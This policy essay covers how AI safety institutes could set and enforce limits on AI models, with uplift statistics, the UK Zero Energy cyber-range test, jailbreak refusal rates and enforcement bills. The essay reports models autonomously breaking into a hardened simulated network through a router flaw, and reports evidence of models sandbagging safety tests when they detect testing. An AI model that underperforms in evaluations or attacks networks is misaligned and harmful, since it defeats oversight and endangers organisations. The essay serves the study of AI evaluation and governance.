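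There are reasonable arguments for a narrow mandate. An institute with a small budget can't test everything, and it should probably start with dangers that only people in government have the classified knowledge to assess. Other authorities already enforce discrimination and privacy laws. People also disagree politically about which answers are biased, so an institute that rules on this may lose the trust of much of the country, and with it any influence over the risks that most people agree on.

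The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected when Britain explicitly removed bias from the scope of its AI safety institute. Suppose a model that ranks job applicants systematically marks down women. It may harm thousands of them without putting anyone's security at risk, and each woman sees only her own rejection. An equality regulator could act, but it seldom has early access to models or staff who can test them. Leaving bias to existing regulators therefore works only if they get the access and staff they need, or if the safety institute tests models for them.

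The British change was less drastic than it sounded, because the institute continued to study political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots. Some Asian governments kept a broad definition of safety. Japan's institute covers fairness, privacy and misinformation in its guide to evaluating AI systems, and the programme behind India's institute has funded research on reducing bias and detecting deepfakes.

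### Who controls the American centre

A narrow mandate has not protected the American centre from political interference. Because no statute defines its work, the administration can change its name, leadership and tasks without asking Congress. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since, according to ABC News. On 29 September the White House presented an executive order on "super intelligence" and an industry accord, and the vice president praised working with companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). By October the centre had "Super Intelligence" in its name, after President Trump's preferred term for AI.

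The centre has also become less open. In June, newspapers reported that the administration had told it to stop publishing its test results. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, protested in a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He accepted that the NSA should examine dangerous cyber abilities, but argued that published findings help companies and researchers. One of his examples was the centre's work on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The centre had used that work to warn American businesses about using the models.

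By November the centre had stopped publishing its reports on particular systems, according to ABC News. It still publishes advice on how to do the tests. NIST is accepting comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guide to measuring uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model's help.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that three of the centre's senior officials were due to move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

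Critics fear that officials close to the president will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Supporters reply that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. The centre's own list of priorities reinforces the critics' worry, because the same staff are supposed to promote American AI and look for its faults. Even if well funded, a centre with that conflict would be less useful to the public than a smaller one that could publish what it found.

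In June, the House science committee advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute makes a body harder to abolish, but it protects the body's independence only if it also specifies who appoints the director and which findings must be public.

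Britain's institute has the same legal weakness. It is part of a ministry, and a minister changed its name and focus in 2025 without an act of Parliament. It has had more money and continues to publish, but the next government could end the funding or the publishing.

### The International Network

On 21 November 2024, institutes and similar offices from ten jurisdictions met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The AI Security Institute (2026) still listed the same ten. India and China are not members, although each has a comparable body.

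The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) set four priorities: research, common testing practices, shared ways of interpreting test results, and including countries at every level of development. It qualifies each with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member has promised to share any particular result.

By mid-2025 the members had run three joint testing exercises. The first used an open-weight model from Meta, the second compared how models behaved in ten languages, including Swahili, and the third tested AI agents. Such exercises show whether differences in results come from the model or from how each institute tests it. They also give smaller institutes some experience testing in their own languages.

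In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name too. The UK government attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain became the network's coordinator. The network's work now centres on the science of testing, as the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes. In July 2026 the members issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which gives testers advice, including on how to set objectives and choose suitable tests.

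Before the network's first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) noted in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that it does not set standards and had no formal procedure for making decisions. They saw it more as a gathering of separate bodies than as a single organisation. They hoped it could develop shared expectations about safety thresholds, but thought it should leave aside the question of how much risk from AI is acceptable, because the answer depends more on values than on evidence.

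Sharing test results is also difficult. Adan and colleagues warned that a company may refuse to cooperate with its own country's institute if it expects that institute to share the findings with nine others. Governments may also withhold results about cyberattacks or weapons. Members pursue national interests as well. In February 2026, the American centre promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, according to NIST (2026), and other members presumably do the same less openly. China, which along with the United States builds leading models, is not in the network, so members have no agreed channel for comparing their tests with China's.

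### Whether any mandate covers acceptable use

None of the nine bodies has the general task of deciding which uses of AI are acceptable. The British institute studies dangerous capabilities, safeguards and some criminal uses, but Parliament decides which uses are crimes. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American centre's mandate is to be the industry's main contact in government for testing and research on "harnessing and securing" commercial systems. President Trump himself restricted certain government uses of AI in June 2026, in a memorandum on national security. The memorandum bans using advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The ban changes little for anyone who already obeys the law, and the centre has no role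 in deciding what is unlawful.

Japan's institute comes somewhat closer to deciding which uses of AI are acceptable. In its evaluation guide, it asks developers to consider high-risk uses and uses outside a system's intended purpose. But the guide is voluntary, and developers decide which of those uses to refuse.

The EU AI Office has the strongest connection to acceptable use. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to include their acceptable use policies in the technical documents that the office can demand. The act does not prescribe what a policy must forbid, so a developer could meet this requirement with a very permissive one. National authorities enforce most of the act's bans on particular uses, such as inferring employees' emotions, but the AI Office can also supervise a product if the same company made the underlying model. It could in principle act against such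 a product if it were a chatbot that manipulates its users, though it would be applying a ban written by EU legislators.

This division of labour suits bodies made up mostly of unelected scientists and officials. But an institute cannot avoid value judgements entirely, because it has to choose what to test. If it tests every month whether AI models help with pathogens but never tests whether they discriminate, legislators will have much better evidence for limiting help with pathogens than for limiting discrimination. Governments make that choice when they write an institute's mandate, and in Britain and the United States they have done so largely without a vote.

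## How institutes could turn a political limit into a measurable one

The experts at the Athens Roundtable wanted AI safety institutes to turn red lines into workable thresholds. Elected bodies would decide which harms are intolerable, and institutes would work out how to tell when a model is close to making one possible. *AI risk thresholds*, a set of recommendations that the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wrote before the 2025 Paris summit, divides the work similarly. Governments would first agree on thresholds in words, such as a model's ability to copy itself or to help someone synthesise a biological agent. Experts would then replace the words with numbers where they could. CFG argues that imperfect limits protect the public better than waiting for certainty, and points out that regulators in radiology and food safety have also relied on expert consensus when they lacked experimental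 data.

### From a statement to a safeguard

Suppose a parliament wants to stop AI from helping untrained people make biological weapons. Seven steps lead from that wish to something a developer can act on:

1. Parliament makes a political statement: no AI model may enable people without scientific training to make a biological weapon.
2. Officials and scientists describe a threat scenario, for instance a small group with a rented laboratory and no specialist that tries to grow a dangerous pathogen.
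3. The institute identifies the capability that would matter most in that scenario. This might be the ability to work out why an experiment has failed, since general information is easy to find without AI.
4. The institute designs a test. Novices attempt a harmless stand-in task, such as growing an ordinary laboratory microbe, some with the model's help and some without it.
5. Parliament or a regulator sets a threshold, which is the test result above which the model counts as dangerous.
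6. The rules specify the safeguard that such a model needs, for example refusals that withstand a fixed number of hours of expert attack. The institute can test this too.
7. The institute revises the test, and the regulator the threshold, as models and methods change.

The political statement covers everyone without scientific training, but the scenario covers only a group with a laboratory, and the test covers only one part of what that group would have to do. A model could do badly on the test and still help a lone attacker obtain a toxin. An institute would therefore need several scenarios for a single political statement, and would have to tell parliament which scenarios it had left out.

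The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a similar sequence for cyberattack risks. It classifies them, sets thresholds, assesses a model's capabilities, adds safeguards and then assesses the safeguards. No parliament is involved at the start, so the developers choose the harms as well as the tests.

A government can set a threshold that is easier to measure by using the amount of computing power a developer uses to train a model. The EU AI Act uses 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and an American executive order used 10²⁶. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, without recruiting novices. But computing power is only a rough sign of danger. A fairly small model trained mainly on biology could fall below the threshold, while a much larger one with no dangerous material in its training data could exceed it. CFG suggested combining a limit on computing power with descriptions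 of dangerous capabilities.

### A worked example of uplift

Suppose the institute recruits 200 novices and randomly assigns them to two groups of 100. Ten people in the group without the model complete the stand-in task, compared with 18 in the group with it. The model's uplift is 8 percentage points, and the success rate with the model is 1.8 times the rate without it.

This model is over the threshold if the regulator worded it as "more than 5 percentage points", but not if it was worded as "at least double".

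The result could also be partly luck, because a different 200 people would have produced somewhat different numbers. Statisticians express this with a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. For the difference between two success rates, the standard error is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 9.6 points, on each side of the observed 8, so it runs from about −2 to +18 points. The true uplift might be zero or more than three times the threshold. The equivalent interval for the ratio runs from about 0.9 to 3.7, which includes 2. The result is therefore inconclusive under both rules, and the regulator also needs to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear.

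| Rule | Best estimate | 95% interval | Crossed on the best estimate? | Crossed if the government must prove danger? | Crossed if the developer must prove safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 percentage points | 8 points | −2 to +18 points | Yes | No | Yes |
| At least double | 1.8 times | 0.9 to 3.7 times | No | No | Yes |

More participants would help, but if the success rates stayed the same, each group would need about 1,000 people before the whole interval lay above 5 points. It would take about 4,700 per group to show that the model less than doubles people's success. Few institutes could supervise that many beginners in a laboratory.

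The burden of proof also affects how much evidence a developer wants. A developer that must prove safety has a reason to pay for a large study, because a small one works against it. If the government must prove danger instead, the developer benefits from any study too small to prove anything.

The regulator cannot use statistics to decide which rule to choose. The argument for counting percentage points is that harm depends on how many more people succeed. If 10,000 novices tried the task in the example, the model would add about 800 successes. On a harder task, 1% might succeed unaided and 3% with the model. The model would triple people's chances but add only 2 points, too few to trigger a 5-point rule. It would still add 200 successes among 10,000 people, which is far too many for a weapon that could kill thousands.

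A ratio may also carry over to the real world somewhat better than the success rates themselves, though nobody can check this safely. The study's success rates will not match those in the real world because the stand-in task is probably easier than making a weapon. However, a ratio can cause alarm over tiny numbers, such as an increase from one success in a million to two.

Choosing between these rules means deciding how much extra danger the public should bear in exchange for a useful model. An institute can calculate how each rule would have affected past models, but it has no better claim than anyone else to make that decision.

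### The British network test of December 2026

Uplift studies measure what people can do with a model, but institutes also test what a model can do alone. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its most difficult test of this kind on 1 December 2026. The test uses Zero Energy, a simulated company network containing sensitive research. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design.

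In AISI's earlier simulations, the builders had left a weak path for the model to find, but nobody planted one in Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether models can discover and exploit a route into such a network on their own.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the set-up in the most detail. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that monitors each computer for attacks. The model starts on a machine connected to the network but has no login for the company's systems. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond the goal, which is to obtain a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research section. With it, a model could control the Windows computers there.

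| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |

All three models come from OpenAI. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

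Twelve runs are few, but the outcome is much clearer than in the uplift example. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in twenty, so the real rate under these conditions is probably higher than that. The conditions are the main source of doubt:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same performance.
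- No human or AI defenders responded to the attack.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could therefore reach protected services without breaking into the outer computers first.
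- The network was small and had no real users, old equipment or cloud services, unlike those of most organisations.

Most of these conditions made the task easier. The absence of users and old equipment may have made it harder, because both give attackers more ways in. AISI thinks a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. It did not measure uplift, which is how much the models would help a human attacker.

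In April, a model from Anthropic became the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the new results as a rapid advance since then.

The test corresponds to the middle steps of the sequence, and OpenAI supplied the threshold. Under the company's framework, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached this level.

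The results fit the second condition better. The models received only a goal, and the target was fairly well defended, although one simulated network is not "many" real systems. How well defended a target must be is debatable, since most companies would expect someone to notice an intruder within 15 hours. A parliament that adopted OpenAI's wording as law would have to settle this, and might decide that a target without defenders does not count.

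OpenAI has also tested the safeguards and reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests designed to get around its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI therefore also monitors users across conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. A rule that required only a high refusal rate would not cover this monitoring, even though much of the protection depends on it.

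None of these measurements settles who should be allowed to use the model, or for what. A government could respond to AISI's result by keeping the model from the public, vetting its users or giving defenders a head start.

### Whether two institutes would get the same answer

A threshold shared by several countries is useful only if their institutes reach the same verdict on the same model. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes checked whether they would by running harmless public tests on an open-weight model from Meta (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). On a set of school mathematics problems, the American team measured 96.4% accuracy, the British team 94.8% and the Singaporean team 89.9%.

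The teams compared their code and records and found that the gap came from how their software read the model's answers and limited their length. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%. If the three governments had agreed on a threshold of 95%, the corrections would have changed Singapore's verdict. Britain's figure would still have been just under the threshold.

Another test measured how well the model answers questions about a text and recognises those it cannot answer. The model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in the Singaporean one and 73.3 in the British one, a difference that better software could not remove. The American team had spent more time improving its instructions to the model and had asked it to reason step by step. For a dangerous capability, the highest score is usually the most relevant, because a determined attacker will also work on the instructions.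 But testers can always try harder, so institutes that share a threshold need to agree on how much effort goes into a test.

The choice of tasks can matter even more. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's third exercise, in which one model succeeded in about 68% of its attempts on one public collection of hacking tasks and about 11% on another. If a rule set the limit only as "more than half of hacking tasks", this model would exceed it on the first collection but not on the second.

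The institutes also had to decide how to count repeated attempts. On the easier collection, the same model solved 39 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others. A model that succeeds in 20% of independent attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The average success rate is the better measure for a company that wants a reliable assistant, but an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed may need only one success.

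The two models in the cyber part of the exercise ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, according to AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. These faults may have made the models look less dangerous than they were, although more capable models would probably have found another way to complete the tasks.

The exercise also compared human judges with AI judges (models that score other models' behaviour). The two AI judges disagreed with people about whether an agent had acted safely in roughly 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were more lenient. This matters for the network's July 2026 advice on automated testing. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, explains that a language model often does the scoring in such tests. Before a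 regulator restricts a model on the basis of an automated score, people should at least check a sample of the answers.

These exercises suggest that institutes can reproduce each other's results if they share their code and settings and investigate every discrepancy. A threshold therefore has to come with a full description of the test, including the tasks, the number of attempts and the effort allowed. Even that may not be enough for a finished product, which combines a model with tools, filters and monitoring. The AI Security Institute lists how to test such systems among the questions the network's members have not yet settled.

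### Who would write the standard

Once institutes agree on a test, international standards can make it available to regulators and companies everywhere. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes three groups of countries that could write these standards, and rates each group on how quickly it could respond to new technology, how widely others would accept its standards, and how much expertise it has.

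| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration: ten countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
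| The global standards committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models reach their answers |

The institutes would have the most influence in the Seoul group, where they would write the standards themselves, and the least in the global committee, which belongs to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Each country has one representative at ISO, usually its national standards body, so an institute could only advise. The committee had 39 participating members in 2024, including Brazil and India, but its standards normally come up for revision only every five years. The paper recommends using all three groups at once for different kinds of standard.

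The paper's choice of a safety threshold as its example for the Seoul group is questionable. Such a threshold involves more political judgement than almost any other standard, and the paper assigns it to the group whose standards the rest of the world would be least likely to accept. The paper argues that countries with similar values can agree faster. That would be reason enough if each member's own parliament adopted the threshold, but a country outside the group could fairly object to having it imposed.

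Since 2024, the International Network has come closest to the Seoul model, although Kenya is a member and Germany and Italy are not members in their own right. The network has produced advice on how to test but has set no thresholds. The United States is its largest member, and NIST said in February 2026 that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of the American centre's efforts, including its draft guidance on automated tests.

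The American–Chinese model has made less progress. China has gained a comparable body since the paper appeared, but it remains outside the network. Britain's institute is due to publish details of new standards before the December G20 summit, which would at least give both governments a text to consider.

The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, has taken up testing. Its *AI Standards for Global Impact* calls for countries to have enough capacity that a test run in Nairobi counts as much as one run in New York. It also calls for consistent definitions, reproducible tests and work to identify missing standards, which means much of this is still preparation. The 2024 paper preferred ISO to the ITU, citing criticism that the ITU's procedures were not rigorous enough and let through politically motivated proposals.

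### Political choices in technical clothing

The most serious objection to this division of labour is that institutes would make political choices without anyone noticing. In the uplift example, someone had to decide who counts as a novice, how long people may work, how closely the stand-in task must resemble the real one and whether to measure uplift in points or as a ratio. Each decision can change whether a model exceeds the limit. If the institute makes them all, unelected officials decide what parliament's limit prohibits.

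One reply is that somebody has to make these choices, and now the developer often does. OpenAI wrote the definition of "Critical" and gave its own model that rating before AISI published its results. Moving such decisions to a public body makes them easier to challenge, but only if the body explains them.

A better reply is to separate the decisions. The institute could present several possible rules and show which existing models each would catch, how many false alarms to expect and what the safeguards would cost. A minister or a parliamentary committee would then choose one and answer for it publicly. On a related point, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), treats good reporting of test results as a precondition for meaningful oversight.

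Tests for weapons can keep their tasks secret while the threshold and the rule for unclear results are public. Critics can object that such tests have to be partly secret, and that busy politicians will sign whatever the experts recommend. That objection holds against the NSA's classified scheme, but it is much weaker when a politician has chosen the rule in public. Politicians may still defer to experts too readily, but voters would at least know who was responsible for the rule.

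### Tests that models outgrow

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer", but the models beat it the first time AISI tested them. AISI has also underestimated how quickly models' cyber abilities improve. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long human experts would need for the hardest cyber tasks the model can reliably complete. In November 2025, it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports.

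Over a year, doubling every eight months multiplies the horizon by 2.8, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9. A regulator that reviewed its thresholds annually using the older, eight-month estimate would be prepared for models with about half the horizon of the ones it got. Reviewing them every five years would be far too slow.

A test that every new model passes is still useful for showing that they have all crossed the threshold, but it can't show how far past it they are. Institutes can prepare by building the next test before models pass the current one, and by setting an early-warning threshold well below the level that would cause serious harm. They could also have each threshold expire on a set date unless someone confirms that it still makes sense. But if no limit applied after a threshold expired, developers would gain from delaying the review, so the stricter rule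 should apply until the review is complete.

### Models that behave differently in a test

A model may also perform worse in a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. According to the newsletter *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to evidence that some models have begun to do this in safety tests. If a model detects that it is being tested, a low score may be weak evidence of what it would do for a real attacker.

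This affects failures much more than successes. The Astra models broke into Zero Energy, so they had the ability to do so, whether or not they recognised the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, though nothing suggests that it was sandbagging. A regulator can therefore be fairly confident that a model has crossed a threshold, but can only provisionally conclude that it hasn't.

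Testers can reduce the problem. Participants in the third joint exercise recommended using realistic tasks and tools, partly to make models less likely to notice the simulation. They also recommended recording an agent's reasoning as well as its final result. Testers can also train a model briefly on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps. The problem is harder for limits on behaviour, where the reassuring result is good conduct, because a model might behave well only while someone is testing it. The rest of the evidence has to come from monitoring after release.

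### Limits that rest on rights

Some limits do not depend on how well a system performs, so there is no threshold to find. People who object to the police identifying everyone at a demonstration do not object less when the software makes fewer mistakes. An accurate system may even be worse for the demonstrators. Better software would not resolve the EU's objection to inferring employees' emotions either.

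Institutes can still measure facts that matter to such limits. The third joint exercise tested whether AI agents leak passwords, bank details and other private information, including when a user's request is innocent but careless. In this part of the exercise, which also covered fraud, the better of the two agents behaved safely in at most about 57% of tasks in any language. A privacy regulator could use figures like these to require better protection, but not to decide whether a company should have collected the information.

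An institute could also find out whether a product sold as a "wellbeing assistant" infers emotions from employees' voices, which would determine whether the European ban applies. But if a regulator turned that ban into a maximum error rate, manufacturers could comply by making the software more accurate, and employees would be monitored more effectively than before. Legislators should keep this kind of prohibition in words and let the courts interpret it, with the institute available as an expert witness.

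## How institutes could help enforce limits

Thresholds and tests achieve little unless someone applies them to real models and acts on the results. Enforcement involves four tasks: checking a model before release, checking that the developer enforces its own rules, learning of violations after release, and imposing consequences. Most AI safety institutes can attempt only the first three, and only as far as developers let them.

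Suppose a model could help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen. The developer's acceptable use policy forbids this use. The developer has also promised that the model will refuse such requests and that the developer will close the accounts of people who keep trying. The table shows who could enforce these limits in a country such as Britain, whose institute depends on developers' consent.

| Task | What the institute can do now | What needs a new law | What belongs to others |
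|---|---|---|---|
| Check the model before release | Test it, if the developer agrees | A right to test any such model or delay its release | A minister or regulator decides whether the risk is acceptable |
| Check that the developer enforces its own rules | Test the refusals, and review procedures if invited | Access to internal records and staff | Consumer-protection authorities act against false promises |
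| Learn of violations after release | Study the incidents that developers choose to share | A duty to report serious incidents | Police investigate crimes, and sector regulators hear complaints |
| Impose a consequence | Advise, and give expert evidence | Power to fine a developer or withdraw a model | Courts punish offenders and award damages |

### What each task requires

Institutes have the most experience with testing models before release. The British institute can only warn a developer whose safeguards fail, but governments sometimes find other ways to limit a release. In June 2026, the Trump administration in effect restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). A statute could make such decisions more predictable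 by requiring published criteria and a right of appeal.

An institute could check some of a developer's promises from outside. It might open 50 ordinary accounts and repeatedly send forbidden requests from each. If the developer closes 30 of the accounts within a week, the measured rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 74%. That would be enough to refute a promise to close 95% of such accounts, and nobody would have to read a real customer's conversations. But a developer's terms may forbid unsolicited safety testing, as OpenAI's do, so the institute would need the company's permission or a law that protects testers. The staff who close accounts also must not know which ones belong to the institute.

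An inspector needs a developer's internal records to find out whether managers overruled an employee who wanted to delay a release, because outside tests can't show this. The inspector also needs a standard to compare the records with. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, supplies part of that standard by requiring large developers to publish documents on how they follow safety practices. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties if they don't comply, according to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025). In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California implements the law to affect AI governance around the world.

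After a model is released, the developer, the victim and the police may each hold part of the evidence about an incident. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that cover incident reporting. In California, developers report severe incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. An emergency office can organise the response to a poisoned water supply, but it would probably need an institute to work out whether a model's help mattered and whether other models have the same weakness.

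Congress is considering another way to learn from incidents. A bipartisan bill would create a cyber and AI review board, DiMolfetta reported in November (*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026). If the board worked like air accident investigators, it would explain what went wrong and leave punishment to others.

How well a fine deters violations depends partly on how likely they are to be discovered. Suppose a company would gain €100 million by skipping a required test and would be fined €300 million if caught. If the chance of discovery is one in four, the expected fine is €75 million, so a company that cares only about money would skip the test. The fine would deter that company only if the chance of discovery were above one in three. An institute that cannot fine anyone can still make fines more effective by finding more violations.

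Some violations must have immediate consequences. A bill from Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). An institute could advise the department on whether shutting down the model would end the danger. The police and the courts would still be responsible for punishing anyone who used the model to grow a pathogen.

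### Four designs

Proposals for a larger role differ mainly in who makes the final decision.

| Design | Who decides | On what evidence | With what sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| An institute that only advises | The developer | Tests the developer agrees to | None, apart from bad publicity |
| An institute with statutory powers | The institute, or a regulator it reports to | Tests and records it can demand | Delay, withdrawal or a fine |
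| Licensed private verifiers | Verifiers judge compliance with the government's thresholds | Audits of models and procedures | A failed audit, which a regulator can act on |
| A treaty network of institutes | The institutes together | Audits across the member states | A pause in development |

An institute that only advises has little influence over a company that can tolerate bad publicity, though the company may speak more openly to the institute than to a regulator.

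In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed statutory powers for Britain's AI safety institute. A body with such powers would share the blame for any harm caused by models it approved. That could make it too cautious, and a developer whose model later caused harm might cite the approval in court. An institute that designed a test, ran it and punished failures would also be judging its own work. Parliament could avoid this by letting the institute demand access and publish findings, while a separate regulator decides what action to take and the developer can appeal.

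Private verifiers could supply staff that most governments lack. Under the Great American AI Act, a draft American law from June 2026, verifiers licensed by the American institute would have audited developers with revenues above $500 million. Developers would also have reported accidents to the institute, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

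If developers choose and pay their verifiers, lenient verifiers get more work. Requiring that the fee not depend on the result helps only a little, because the developer can hire someone else next year. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, economists randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were much less likely to pass a factory that exceeded the legal limit than auditors chosen and paid by the factories. The factories they audited then polluted less. An AI regulator could adopt all these measures, although far fewer people are qualified to audit a frontier model than to measure factory pollution.

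Verifiers also can't check everything. *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for American regulation, points out that the federal government has classified intelligence and secure computing facilities that no private company can replicate. A sensible division would have the institute test for weapons knowledge and verifiers audit security, record-keeping and complaint handling.

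Some researchers propose a treaty that would let a network of AI safety institutes pause development. The network would often have to act on early evidence, since a model still in training can't be tested in its finished form. Testers could examine intermediate versions and how well the developer protects the weights. The network would sometimes pause a harmless project, which would raise the question of who pays for the delay.

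The existing International Network is a weak basis for enforcing limits. It has no formal procedure for making decisions, China is not a member, and most members cannot compel even their own companies. If seven of its ten members voted to pause an American model against Washington's wishes, the United States would probably ignore the order or leave. If every member had a veto instead, the country with the most to lose from a pause could always prevent it. A more modest treaty would not guarantee a pause, but it might require each government to respond to a joint finding within two weeks and publish its reasons, even if it chose to do nothing.

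### Three American bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before the US Congress that combine parts of these designs. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests | Who decides, and by what standard | Main sanction |
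|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers | The government can block a model, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards | A blocked release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Developers need approval before every release of an advanced model | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary applies safety standards set by the government | A blocked release, civil penalties and liability for harm |

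The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts come closest to the design with private verifiers, although MONITOR adds a licence. Without binding standards, verifiers under FRONTIER might mostly check whether a developer keeps its own promises. Campaign groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen want more than that. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), they asked for mandatory standards set by the government, "not AI companies", and for compulsory independent audits.

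The SAFE AI Act would create something closer to an institute with statutory powers. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before public release. This American institute could also require developers to limit how fast capabilities grow and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Of the three bills, this one comes closest to the treaty's power to pause development, but a single government would hold that power.

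Under the same bill, developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a company's systems, the company might win damages without proving that anyone at the developer intended the break-in. Liability gives developers a reason to prevent harms that no tester thought of. It works less well for a catastrophe such as a pandemic, because no company could pay for all the damage.

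The SAFE AI Act's sponsors describe it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. In February, the British institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate continued, the length would grow about fourteenfold in 18 months.

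The bills also have little time left. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act only on 3 December, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican sponsor. This Congress ends in early January, when unpassed bills lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next one.

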